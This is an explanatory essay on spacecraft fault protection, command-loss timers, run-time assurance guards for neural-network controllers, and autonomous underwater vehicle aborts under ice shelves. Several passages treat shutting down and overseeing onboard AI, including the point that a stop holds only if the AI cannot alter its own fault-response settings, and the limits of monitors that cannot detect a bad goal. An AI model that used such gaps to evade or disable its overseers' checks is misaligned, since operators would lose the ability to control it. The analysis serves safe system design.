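On November 2, operators ordered a routine adjustment of the solar panels. The panels drove against a mechanical stop, and the orbiter went into safe mode. It sent a series of alarms, then a last message indicating that it was stable. It had turned so that sunlight fell on the radiator meant to cool one of its two batteries. That battery overheated, and eventually both ran down. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* estimates that the orbiter lost control of its orientation within 11 hours. Its antenna was pointing the wrong way, so it could not report its condition.

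Electronic Design reports that the programmed safety response did not check whether the new orientation would overheat anything. JPL's 1995 practice had called for this check, since it requires a safe attitude to stay within the limits on radiators. The operators followed their existing recovery procedures, but these did not catch the errors. Fault protection had detected a real problem, and its response led to the loss of the craft. Eleven hours would have been plenty of time to send a command to Mars, if the operators had known what to send and the orbiter had been able to receive it.

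### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft has difficulty detecting a fault in its receiver because no commands arrive whether the receiver is broken or Earth simply hasn't sent any. Engineers therefore use a command-loss timer, which counts down continuously and resets to its full value whenever the craft receives a valid command. If the timer reaches zero, the craft responds as if something is blocking commands from Earth and starts trying to fix the problem.

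Morgan lists such a response for the deep-space probes Cassini and Stardust, but not for CloudSat, a satellite in Earth orbit. Cassini's timer usually ran for several days. When it expired, the craft went into safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. From Saturn, the Earth always appears close to the Sun, so the antenna pointed roughly at Earth even if the craft didn't know Earth's exact position. If no command came, the craft changed radio units and antennas one group at a time, waiting five to seven hours after each change. If none of these changes worked, it switched to its other main computer and began again.

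Most fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm cannot keep a spacecraft reconfiguring itself forever. The command-loss response instead repeats until a command arrives. Once a command got through, Cassini stayed in the configuration that had worked.

Any valid command restarts the command-loss timer, even one that does nothing else. When solar noise began to destroy some of the commands sent to STEREO, its operators opened each contact by sending ten test commands, and later thirty, to make sure at least one got through.

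### Choosing the length

The timer must outlast every planned silence, with some time to spare for missed contacts. It must also expire while the craft can still save itself or make its next essential maneuver:

longest planned silence + allowance for missed contacts < timer < longest time the craft can manage without commands

Suppose a Mars orbiter with a seven-day command-loss timer is about to enter a two-week solar conjunction, during which operators send no commands. Engineers usually prepare by sending two weeks of instructions and then waiting, according to SciTechDaily. The last command arrives on day 0. After a week of normal operation, the timer expires and the craft enters safe mode, which cancels the second week of instructions. If it follows a response like Cassini's, it waits 15 hours and then starts to exchange radio parts. By day 14 it has made about twenty changes or more,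 none of which could have helped because operators were not sending commands.

When the operators return, the craft is healthy but has lost a week of work and may be receiving on an antenna they don't expect. The changes could also have caused a real fault, because switching healthy hardware off and on can make it fail, as Hogan notes.

Operators can prevent all this by changing the timer from seven days to 21 before the conjunction and changing it back afterwards. If the receiver fails on day 1, the craft will not try its spare until day 21. Nobody would have been using the receiver for the first 14 days anyway, so the longer setting loses operators at most a week of contact.

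*EJ-4 Sequence Overview Part 1/2* (1993), a planning chart for that autumn, lists commands to set the command-loss timer on Galileo, NASA's probe to Jupiter, to 31 days and to 14 days around a solar conjunction. The longer setting was presumably for the conjunction itself.

### STEREO and the timer nobody could change

Each of the twin STEREO spacecraft had one command-loss timer in software and another in hardware. Operators could adjust or turn off only the software timer. The hardware timer ran for 72.332 hours, which suited the plan for daily contacts and the first weeks after launch in 2006, when a craft might need a maneuver every few days to avoid hitting the Earth. In almost eight years, the hardware timer never expired on either craft.

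STEREO Ahead's designers had planned a two-year mission, with a goal of five years. In its ninth year, the craft was due to pass behind the Sun and be out of contact for 105 days. The hardware timer would expire about every three days, 35 times in all. Each time, it would switch off the instruments, restart the computers and radio, and turn off the star tracker, a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars. The original safe mode then relied on gyroscopes, which were wearing out.

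Engineers could not alter the reset, so they changed what happened right after it. The craft would load its normal software instead of the old safe-mode program and use the star tracker to control its orientation. It would also try three antennas in turn, one each day. The ground simulator could not fully reproduce the reset, so the team tested the new arrangement in space on STEREO Ahead in July 2014 and found only minor problems.

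In late September, they repeated the test on the other craft, STEREO Behind. They sent no commands for three days, and on October 1 the timer expired and reset the craft as expected. Its radio signal came back on time but disappeared a few minutes later. Engineers recovered a few packets of telemetry from recordings. The star tracker had been slow to recognize the stars, so the craft had turned on its gyroscopes, one of which had failed and was giving false readings. Ossing and colleagues believe that the craft tried to correct a rotation that did not exist, set itself spinning and turned its solar panels away from the Sun. Operators regained contact in August 2016, after more than 22 months, but last detected its signal a month later.

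STEREO Ahead survived all 35 resets in 2015, but they caused four low-voltage shutdowns, and one of the wheels that turn the craft stopped responding until operators switched it off and on again. Ossing and colleagues conclude that a hardware command-loss timer should be adjustable after launch. With an adjustable timer, they would have chosen a longer setting and avoided every reset during the blackout. They also want operators to be able to change what a reset does, because the timer's reset turned off the star tracker, which contributed to the loss of STEREO Behind. A failing gyroscope also contributed to that loss.

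### Voyager 2's scheduled realignment

A spacecraft can also recover contact on a schedule, without detecting any fault. On July 21, 2023, operators sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometers away, and the error stopped it from receiving ordinary commands or returning data. But it was programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on October 15 (JPL, *NASA Mission Update*, 2023).

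On August 1, the operators reported that several antennas together had picked up the probe's carrier signal. The signal was too faint to carry readable data, but it showed that the probe was still working. They then sent a much stronger command, which JPL called a "shout", from a large antenna in Australia, telling the probe to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the operators waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data resumed on August 4, two weeks after the mistake. Without the shout, the silence would probably have lasted 86 days.

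The shout might have failed, but the operators could take that risk because they had the scheduled reset as a backup. Unlike a monitor, a scheduled reset works even if the craft has not detected a problem. However, it is slow and can correct only the kinds of mistakes its designers anticipated. Resetting Voyager 2's orientation, for example, would not have helped if the July commands had switched off its receiver.

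### When the craft must not stop

Safe mode is designed on the assumption that stopping is safe, which is not always true. A probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment to slow down and enter orbit. If a minor fault puts it into safe mode and cancels the burn, it will fly past the planet in working order and may never get another chance to enter orbit.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops when it detects a fault, and fail-operational if it carries on with its task, usually by switching to spare equipment. Hogan defines fail-safe more strictly, as covering only a craft that falls back to a passive state, such as letting gravity hold it steady, while it waits for help. Hogan counts a craft that actively keeps its solar panels facing the Sun as fail-operational, even if it has stopped its planned work. By that definition, most of the safe modes described here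 are fail-operational for the craft but fail-safe for its mission, which stops.

JPL puts finishing a critical event, such as orbit insertion, ahead of the spacecraft's safety. A fault response may pause the critical sequence to make a repair, but the computer must then continue the sequence, whereas an ordinary sequence would stay canceled. Engineers may also disable monitors whose false alarms could interrupt the event. JPL normally requires that false alarms not endanger the spacecraft, but during critical events it relaxes this requirement to a goal.

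If a craft already in orbit misses an engine burn and can try again in a few hours or days, it can go into safe mode while people work out a new plan. NASA's handbook contrasts this with a craft in an unstable low orbit, which must raise its orbit at once and so has to switch to another propulsion system and work out a new burn by itself. During a landing, a craft can have anywhere from seconds down to milliseconds to respond to a fault, so everything it might need has to be on board and automatic.

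People therefore have the least control at the most dangerous moments. Signals are too slow for them to intervene, and they have deliberately restricted the automatic stop. They exercise control beforehand, by deciding which faults may interrupt the event and testing what the software will do.

### A stop that needs no message from Earth

Fault protection can stop an AI on a spacecraft without a message from Earth. If the AI runs on its own computer in the payload, designers can treat that computer as a non-essential load, so that safe mode cuts its power. If the AI is a planner on the main computer, safe mode can cancel its plan along with any other stored sequence and leave people to start a new one. Neither step requires the AI to cooperate or work properly.

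The command-loss timer makes such a stop possible even when the uplink is broken. In the STEREO tests, operators sent nothing for three days, and both craft reset themselves on schedule. But the stop comes only after days or weeks, and any routine command postpones it. Most command-loss responses exist to restore contact, so designers would have to make theirs also shut down the AI and keep it off.

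The stop is reliable only if the AI cannot change it. JPL's practice lets both operators and stored sequences turn fault responses on and off, and it requires telemetry to show which ones are on. If an AI writes the sequences, designers would need to prevent it from changing those settings. Neither software nor operators could change STEREO's hardware timer. A timer that only ground commands can adjust would be a reasonable compromise. Even then, a stop can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did on the rover Spirit in 2004 and the communications satellite Galaxy 15 in 2010.

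The more basic limit is that the monitors can detect a hot battery, a falling voltage or an unexpected spin, but not a bad goal. Suppose an AI planner on a healthy satellite misreads its instructions and spends a month photographing the wrong coastline. As long as it keeps the battery charged and the equipment cool, no reading crosses a threshold, and the watchdog timer doesn't trip because the program is still running normally.

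This gap is partly deliberate. To keep fault protection simple, JPL does not require it to guard against sabotage or operator errors, and usually not against design errors either. Hogan reports that most spacecraft failures come from causes that affect both a unit and its spare, usually errors in specification, design or implementation. A spare is little help with a design error, Hogan explains, because it has the same design. Two computers running the same AI model would likely make the same bad choice, so switching to the backup would probably not help.

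According to Hogan, fault protection can also go beyond physical faults and block inappropriate commands from people on the ground before they run. He warns that this makes the system more complex and more intrusive in normal operations, and says engineers and operators should agree early on how much authority to give it. Run-time assurance applies a similar check to an onboard controller, using a simple monitor that takes over before the controller leaves safe limits.

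## Guarding a learned controller with simpler software

A learned controller can pass every test and still do something dangerous in a situation nobody tested. Engineers usually build such controllers as neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculations. For steering spacecraft, they mostly train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries moves in a simulator and receives a score for good ones.

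Engineers can't check the resulting rule line by line or test every case. A network that the University of Würzburg flew on a small satellite takes 39 numbers as input, including the craft's pointing error, rotation and wheel speeds. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁹ combinations, and a computer trying a billion per second would need more than 10²² years. Many of those combinations could never occur in flight, but real readings can also take far more than ten values. In *LeLaR*, their paper on that controller, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) warn that neural networks tend to do well on cases between their training examples and fail on cases outside them.

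A mathematical proof can cover endless cases at once, but so far only for small problems. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that a neural network docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions would eventually succeed, and never crash, from any starting point within a defined region. They call this state of the art, but say such methods work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple motion. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), verification methods have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers they were needed for.

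Run-time assurance gets around this problem. Engineers leave the network unproven and instead verify a much simpler piece of software that sits between the network and the thrusters. In each cycle, often once a second:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would take the craft.
3. If the craft would stay within safe limits, the action goes through unchanged.
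4. If not, the simpler software substitutes a safe action.

The monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so the same guard can check a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. It runs on board, so it needs no signal from Earth. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe mode as a rudimentary form of run-time assurance, but they want a guard that corrects the unsafe action and lets the work continue.

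### Defining safety

Engineers write each limit as a function h(x), where x is the state of the craft: its position, speed, temperature and so on. The function gives the margin that remains before the craft breaks the limit. The safe set is every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0

If there are several limits, each has its own h, and the craft is safe only if none of them is negative.

A craft can be within its limits now and still be unable to stay within them. A car one meter from a wall at 50 kilometers per hour hasn't hit it yet, but its brakes can't prevent the crash. Engineers therefore include in the safe set only states from which the craft can stay inside the set with the thrust it actually has.

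That set can be very hard to work out in advance for a complicated craft. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller on board, and accept a proposed action only if the backup could still keep the craft within its limits afterwards. This takes more computing, and the simulation can only cover a limited time ahead.

### Switching and correcting

The simpler kind of guard, called the Simplex architecture, switches between the learned controller and a backup controller that engineers have already verified. If the learned controller's proposed action would keep the craft in the safe set, the guard passes it on. Otherwise, the guard uses the backup's action.

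The other kind changes the proposed action as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function, which is a margin h together with a rule about how fast that margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The craft may reduce its margin, but it must do so more slowly as less remains, and it may not reduce it below zero. If α(h) = kh, where k is a constant, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. If many actions satisfy the condition, the guard picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

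### Docking at a safe speed

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, worked out both kinds of guard for a spacecraft approaching a target. The craft must slow down as it gets closer:

v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁r

In this formula, v is the craft's speed relative to the target and r is the distance between them. The constant ν₀ is 0.2 meters per second, the highest allowed docking speed. The constant ν₁ is 4n, where n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. The margin is therefore h = 0.2 + 0.004108r − v.

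| Distance to target | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4.31 m/s |
| 500 m | 2.25 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.24 m/s |
| Contact | 0.20 m/s |

A craft that flew exactly at the limit would take about twelve and a half minutes to cover the last kilometer.

The craft has a mass of 12 kilograms and can push with up to 1 newton along each axis, which changes its speed by 0.083 meters per second each second. Suppose it is 500 meters from the target, heading straight for it at 2 meters per second, and the controller keeps commanding full thrust toward it. The margin is 0.254 meters per second. The sums below leave out the effects of orbital motion, which are small at this range.

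A switching guard that looks one second ahead allows the first two seconds of thrust. The craft reaches 2.08 meters per second after one second, against a limit of 2.25, and 2.17 after two, against a limit of 2.24. The guard rejects a third second of thrust because it would bring the craft to 2.25, when the limit will have fallen to 2.23. The backup instead sets the thrust that puts the craft exactly on the limit, then brakes with about 0.11 newtons to keep it there as the limit falls.

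A correcting guard steps in immediately. Suppose α(h) = 0.05h. At 2 meters per second, the approach alone lowers the speed limit by 0.0082 meters per second each second. If a is the acceleration toward the target, the condition becomes

−0.0082 − a ≥ −0.05 × 0.254

so a can be at most 0.0045 meters per second squared. The guard cuts the thrust from 1 newton to about 0.05. As the margin shrinks, the permitted thrust falls to zero and then turns into gentle braking.

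Dunlap and colleagues simulated both kinds of guard. Each had one version that used a safe set worked out in advance and another that simulated the backup on board. The controller was a conventional program, not a neural network. It flew aggressively, ignored the limits and broke them when unguarded. All four guards kept the craft safe, but the switching guard that simulated its backup repeatedly flipped between the two controllers. Correcting was smoother, but with a safe set worked out in advance it took 3.25 times as much computing as switching. The versions that simulated the backup took 11 and 13 times as much. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching for weak processors and correcting for operational use where the computer is powerful enough.

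The guarantee holds only if the thrusters are strong enough to keep the craft within the limit. The paper's formula for checking this leaves out the craft's mass. With the mass included, the thrusters can supply the 0.36 newtons needed in the worst case at 1 kilometer, but not the 3.4 newtons needed at 10 kilometers, the greatest distance the paper considers. The omission may be harmless, because the paper also caps speed at 10 meters per second along each axis, and the worst case at 10 kilometers assumes 41 meters per second. An error like this is fairly easy to find because the guard is a few lines of algebra, whereas a bad rule among the weights of a neural network would be much harder to find.

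### When the guard keeps control

The guards in the docking example hand control back as soon as the controller proposes a safe action. Dunlap and colleagues also describe a backup that stays in charge until some condition is met, for instance while people investigate strange behavior. For docking, it would steer the craft onto an elliptical path around the target, which it could follow without using fuel. Safe mode remains the last resort.

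The parking path is especially useful when the link is slow. It turns a problem that could become critical in minutes into one that can wait for people to analyze the telemetry and reply.

People also keep control by setting the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) on a guard that enforces 14 limits at once, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. In their prototype interface, operators can change the value of a limit, rank the limits by priority or turn one off. They can also override the network with scripted commands. The team found many more ways for operators to direct the guard than to direct the network. Operators can choose among networks trained for different priorities, such as saving fuel, but have few ways to direct the one they choose. The team deferred tests of how well operators work with the interface.

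### Controllers that come to depend on the guard

Engineers can also keep a guard running during training so that the network never crashes, but this can leave the network unable to fly safely without the guard. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation, some with guards and some without, and tested them with the guard on and off. One set of controllers, trained to dock in two dimensions, succeeded 92 percent of the time with the guard on and 34 percent with it off.

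Penalizing a controller during training each time the guard stepped in made it less likely to depend on the guard, but did not always prevent this. In two dimensions, success still fell from 73 to 46 percent when the guard was off. In three dimensions, it was about 90 percent with or without the guard. Partly by chance, some controllers became dependent while others trained in the same way did not. The most reliable method was to train without a guard and penalize the controller for breaking the limits.

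These results matter for a craft that people can't reach. Engineers who treat the guard as a second layer of protection are assuming that the network is reasonably safe without it. They can only know this by testing the network with the guard off, and a simulator is the sensible place to do that.

### Learned controllers in flight

On May 27, 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimeters wide that uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, called APIARY. The network used the robot's velocity, rotation and distance from its goal to calculate the force and torque to apply. Its designers trained it in many simulations at once, some with different masses, so that it would cope with differences between the simulator and the real robot.

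The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight maneuvers. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way and moved half a meter, but its first attempt to dock again failed. When the robot's position error exceeded the threshold set for the learned controller, onboard software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the signal dropped out. In simulation and on the ground, the learned controller had been less accurate than the standard one but still met Astrobee's requirements.

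This was a simple working example of the switching design. The software responded to an error after it had occurred rather than predicting it, which was acceptable for a small, slow robot that can safely hover in place.

The Würzburg controller first flew on October 30, 2025, on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. It turned the satellite to a chosen attitude by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. Djebko and colleagues had trained it entirely in simulation. In the first maneuver, it brought the error below 1 degree on every axis in 114 seconds, then held the attitude for more than four and a half minutes. On December 17, a retrained version completed seven maneuvers within a 15-minute session, each in 44 to 96 seconds. The satellite measured these errors with its own gyroscopes, which track how far it has turned from its starting attitude but can't confirm where it is actually pointing.

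InnoCube's learned controller ran alongside a guard that the team calls a Safety Cage, which compared telemetry with limits that operators could change by command. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, or a wheel exceeded its speed limit, the guard would shut off the learned controller and send no further commands to the wheels. People would then have to reset the system. The satellite could drift safely because the solar panels on all its long sides supply enough power even while it tumbles. A craft that has to keep its panels facing the Sun would need a backup that can steer.

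The team also retrained the network to keep the satellite's turning speed well below the guard's limit. They had trained the first version with no limit on turning speed, so it might have tripped the guard on a large maneuver. The retraining penalized turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the guard's limit.

In the US military's test, the simpler software guarding the learned controller could not act. AFRL (2026) announced on July 28 that a neural network, uploaded to a small satellite already in orbit, had controlled the satellite's orientation without human intervention. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, and the test took place within a single orbit. According to the announcement, the network steered the satellite precisely to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

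The flight carried two protective systems. One, which AFRL calls a watchdog, detects when the AI is approaching a situation that nobody has verified it for. This is not the watchdog timer that restarts a stalled computer. The other, a run-time assurance guard, monitors the satellite's state and the network's output. Both ran in "shadow mode", meaning they computed their responses but could not carry them out. AFRL mentions no other fallback.

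Shadow mode is a sensible way to find out how often a new guard would raise false alarms before giving it authority. But it meant that neither system protected the network while the network was steering. Engineers could also run the network in shadow mode while a proven controller steers.

The three tests show that networks trained in simulation can control real hardware in space for short periods. They provide much less evidence about safety over months. Each session lasted minutes, or at most one orbit, and none of the tasks was urgent.

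### What a guard can't catch

A guard enforces only the limits that people think to write down. A guard with no temperature limit would have allowed the turn that overheated Mars Global Surveyor's battery. Limits can also conflict, for example when the craft has to turn its antenna toward a ground station but doing so would point a sensitive camera at the Sun, so Hobbs and colleagues let operators rank the limits.

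The guard also depends on its sensors. On December 15, the measured speed of one of InnoCube's wheels jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion showed that the wheel's actual speed had not changed. The guard's limit for that wheel was 700. If the wheel had been turning at 600, the same error would have made the guard shut off a controller that was working properly. An error in the other direction could hide a real problem. On STEREO Behind, a guard that relied on the failed gyroscope would also have received false readings. Engineers can give the guard its own sensors, but these add weight and use power.

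The monitor's predictions can be wrong even if the readings are right. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, a delay the simulator did not include. If the thrusters in the docking example had the same 20-second delay, a craft moving at the speed limit 500 meters out would travel another 45 meters. The limit there is 0.19 meters per second lower, so the craft would be going about 9 percent too fast. Hobbs and colleagues cite a method that allows for disturbances up to a known size, but engineers still have to estimate that size correctly.

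Like fault protection, run-time assurance does little to correct a bad goal. If a language-model agent sends commands to the thrusters, a guard can check those commands just as it would check a neural network's. But if operators ask the agent to inspect one satellite and it chooses another by mistake, the docking guard would keep the approach speed safe without detecting the mistake.

Operators can turn part of a goal into a measurable limit. For instance, they could forbid the craft to come within a kilometer of any satellite except the one they named, and the guard could enforce that using distance alone. But they can't write a function h(x) that measures whether the agent understood what they wanted. An onboard planner raises the same difficulty, though its operators choose the list of activities. With a language model, operators would have to anticipate the harmful goals and find a way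 to detect each one by measurement.

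## Undersea and polar machines out of contact

Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) depend on simple onboard rules more than most spacecraft do. For most of a mission, operators can send an AUV only short, slow messages, and they can send none when it is deep under an ice shelf. Unattended polar stations have much better links, but for most of the year nobody can travel to one to replace a broken cable.

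### What gets through the water

At the surface, a vehicle can reach a nearby ship by Wi-Fi and anyone else through the Iridium satellite network. It loses both when it dives. Sound still gets through, but it carries little data, and echoes from the seabed and the surface distort the signal.

In 2017, NATO members recognized JANUS, a common standard that lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange acoustic messages. NATO's research center in La Spezia, Italy, had worked on it for ten years. A JANUS transmitter switches among 13 frequencies from one bit to the next, so the echo of one bit arrives when the receiver is already listening on another frequency. This makes the link robust but slow, at most 125 bits per second. At that rate, a 20-byte command takes just over a second and a one-megabyte photograph takes almost 18 hours.

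*Comparative Analysis of Throughput Maximization Strategies in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Cosimo, Montanari and colleagues, 2024) compared JANUS with BPSK, a faster method that encodes bits in the phase of a single tone. Each test sent at least 50 packets through shallow water near Venice or La Spezia. JANUS generally delivered a larger share of its packets, and it delivered all of them in most of the La Spezia tests. BPSK usually delivered more data, but its fastest version delivered nothing, possibly because of an echo sounder on a nearby yacht. JANUS used 3 to 30 times as much energy per bit sent. An operator could sensibly use JANUS for an order to abort, which is short and has to arrive, and BPSK for survey data.

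Buoys can extend the link by relaying acoustic messages over radio or satellite, so engineers ashore can supervise a vehicle. In a 2019 exercise off Portugal, NATO used JANUS to connect various surface and underwater craft, as Rands reported in *NATO exercise explores unmanned and underwater connectivity*.

### Permission to start and reasons to stop

Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, describe control software for a typical survey. The vehicle moves to a safe distance from its ship and waits for an order to dive. Once it has reached its target depth, calibrated its compass and turned on its instruments, it waits for an acoustic order to continue. It does not begin the survey without both orders. After that it needs no further contact to carry on, although operators can still send it new waypoints or order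 it to surface.

The software continually repeats its checks in order of priority. It checks for danger first, then for permission to proceed, then for new orders, and only then continues the survey. Engineers can therefore make the survey plan more complicated without changing the check for leaks.

The vehicle aborts if it goes too deep, gets too close to the seabed, springs a leak, or finds its propeller or a fin stuck. Operators can also set it to abort when the battery runs low, the mission overruns or contact has been lost for too long. In the open ocean, a typical abort goes like this:

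1. The vehicle cancels its mission.
2. It drops a weight to make itself more buoyant.
3. It rises to the surface.
4. It reports its position by satellite and waits for a ship.

The abort must stay in force even if the problem that triggered it disappears. In an example from Sprague and colleagues, a leak might stop as the vehicle rises and the water pressure falls, but the vehicle continues to the surface and stays there until someone collects it.

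Dropping the weight usually ends the mission, so some vehicles, such as underwater gliders, which travel by changing their buoyancy, first try to surface without dropping it. The manual for Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider* lists a leak detector, a jettison weight and a "burn wire" that releases the weight when an electric current corrodes the wire in sea water. A log from a glider run by Rutgers University (2023) gives a working depth of 360 meters and a crush depth of 400 meters. The glider aborted its mission because of an error in its mission software, but it was shallower than its working depth and kept its weight. The software was also checking whether the glider had taken too long to surface, had failed to rise or had a broken depth sensor, each presumably a reason to drop the weight. Another glider's log, from Rutgers University (2022), records a leak in the forward compartment,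 followed by repeated messages that the program had started burning the wire.

A third glider's log gives "no comms for a while" as the reason it surfaced in May 2022 (Rutgers University, 2022). The rule that made it surface resembles a spacecraft's command-loss timer, but the response is simpler because surfacing normally restores the satellite link. The *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010) advise setting the time limit for a no-contact abort long enough for everything else in the mission to happen first.

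An abort can work as designed and still fail to bring the vehicle up. The British vehicle Autosub2 plowed into the seabed during a trial because its altimeter was faulty. Its nose filled with so much sediment that the vehicle was too heavy to surface even after dropping its weight, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*. The team could track it by sound and later returned it to service.

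In 2014, the crew supporting Nereus, an American research vehicle for the deepest parts of the ocean, sent it abort codes many times without a reply. Nearly 13 hours after the first attempt, they saw debris on the surface, according to a timeline published by UNOLS, a group of American oceanographic institutions. While they were sending the codes, they could not tell whether only the modem had failed or the vehicle itself was broken.

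The fault history of Autosub3, Autosub2's successor, shows the uses and limits of acoustic commands. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis list two missions on which the vehicle headed in the wrong direction and operators stopped it with an acoustic command. On three later missions, its acoustic unit sent no replies. Operators also ended one mission early, although the vehicle was working properly, because they believed it was missing its waypoints. They had put a couple of the waypoints in the wrong place.

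### When the vehicle can't surface

An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, typically 180 meters thick even at its seaward edge. If a vehicle drops its weight under an ice shelf, it floats up against the ice and stays there. It can't use radio or satellites, and a ship can't reach it. Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovering a stranded vehicle at almost zero. A remotely operated vehicle might reach it within a few hundred meters of the edge. Farther in, people could drill down through the ice, but this would be very expensive and they would need to know exactly where to drill.

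Engineers therefore have to replace the usual abort with something else:

- The vehicle can return toward open water, if it still has propulsion and knows roughly where it is.
- It can wait, which helps if drifting ice has temporarily covered the exit, but uses up the battery.
- It can go to an agreed recovery point and home in on a sound beacon there.

None of these works after a total loss of power. They also conflict in some cases. For example, a vehicle with a slow leak should turn back at once, but one that has lost track of its position might only travel farther under the ice if it tried to.

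Autosub3's missions beneath Pine Island Glacier in 2009 show how much operators have to decide in advance. Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues explain in *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (2012) that each run under the ice began with five hours in open water, during which the team could follow the vehicle's progress and send an abort signal. Once the vehicle was more than 5 kilometers under the ice, the team lost all contact with it. The ship then left for other work and returned to the recovery point at the programmed time.

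The vehicle navigated by dead reckoning, working out its position from its speed, direction and time traveled. It measured its speed by bouncing sound off the seabed or the ice, and it could not correct its position by GPS until it surfaced. On one mission, about 55 kilometers from open water, it followed the underside of the ice up into a crevasse and hit the side wall, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Visit to the Pine Island Glacier*. It got itself out and returned with minor damage. The team repaired it and sent it under the ice twice more.

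Autosub3 covered 510 kilometers under the ice in six missions. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues wrote in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (2009) that any significant technical failure would have meant losing the vehicle, with "no hope of recovery" from 60 kilometers in.

The fallback can itself go wrong. In an earlier open-water trial, Autosub3 went into homing mode just before a dive and headed north. Homing should have stopped after two minutes, but a configuration error would have kept the vehicle on its last heading indefinitely. The team stopped it by acoustic command and caught up with it by ship, neither of which would have been possible under an ice shelf.

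For short missions, operators can also have the vehicle trail an optical fiber about a millimeter thick, which restores supervision by letting people watch its sensor data live while it is under the ice. However, the length of the fiber limits how far the vehicle can go, and the fiber could snag.

### The losses of Autosub2 and Ran

Autosub2 became trapped on its second mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, on February 16, 2005, about 15 kilometers from the open sea. Griffiths and Trembanis put the ice above it at 250 meters, while Griffiths (2005), in *Autosub under ice*, gave 200. The team knew exactly where the vehicle was because its beacon still worked, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, but they had no way to get it out.

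A board of inquiry attributed the loss of Autosub2 to a technical failure on board but could not identify which one, because nobody could examine the wreck. In the *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), the board judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. Fazackerley's 2005 newspaper account, *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, describes the vehicle trying to float to the surface after it got into trouble. That would fit an abort, but survey vehicles are usually slightly buoyant, so one that had lost power would probably have drifted up too. The vehicle's known location therefore did not reveal the cause.

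The board also estimated the chance that the original fault came from manufacturing or assembly (52 percent), maintenance (25 percent), design (14 percent), operations (7 percent) or outside factors (1 percent). These are expert judgments about a vehicle that nobody could inspect. The team could still act on them, and the board recommended more attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It also criticized the designers for having no formal procedure for assessing risk.

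If an abort command did cause the loss, the vehicle carried out a response that is safe in open water. Mars Global Surveyor had a similar problem when its safe mode turned a battery toward the Sun. An abort that operators have tested many times at sea can be the wrong response under ice, even if every part works.

Ran, a University of Gothenburg vehicle, disappeared early in 2024 and left even less evidence. It had made several successful dives that season, but on the last planned dive it failed to appear at its programmed meeting point. The expedition's ship, the Korean icebreaker Araon, broke off its journey home to search. The crew used acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing, according to *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* (2024), a statement from the university. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research program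 Ran was working for, reported that the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, thought it was "very likely still deep under Dotson Ice Shelf".

Even the date is uncertain. The collaboration gives the first weekend of February, and the university gives January. The university's statement was online by Friday, February 2, before that weekend, so January is more likely.

Nobody knows whether Ran hit the ice, lost power, leaked or got trapped because its position estimate was wrong. It had been used under ice far more than Autosub2. Wåhlin told the university, in remarks that the EAS Newsletter reprinted, "Experience from over 40 missions below ice gave us confidence, but ..." The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* reports that the university has ordered a replacement with insurance money and a donation, and expects delivery this winter.

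### Putting a number on the risk

After losing Autosub2, its operators wanted to estimate the risk to Autosub3 before sending it under ice. They had many records of faults but almost none of losses. As of the 2007 paper by Griffiths and Trembanis, only two autonomous underwater vehicles had attempted missions under an ice shelf. One was lost on its first mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second.

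Griffiths and Trembanis proposed asking experts to go through the fault history and estimate, for each fault, the chance that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in four settings. Their worked example is a real software bug on Autosub1. Seven hours after launch, it made the vehicle circle endlessly at its normal depth. The team found it easily by listening for its acoustic pinger. One expert gave these probabilities that the bug would cause a loss:

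| Setting | Probability of loss from this fault |
|---|---|
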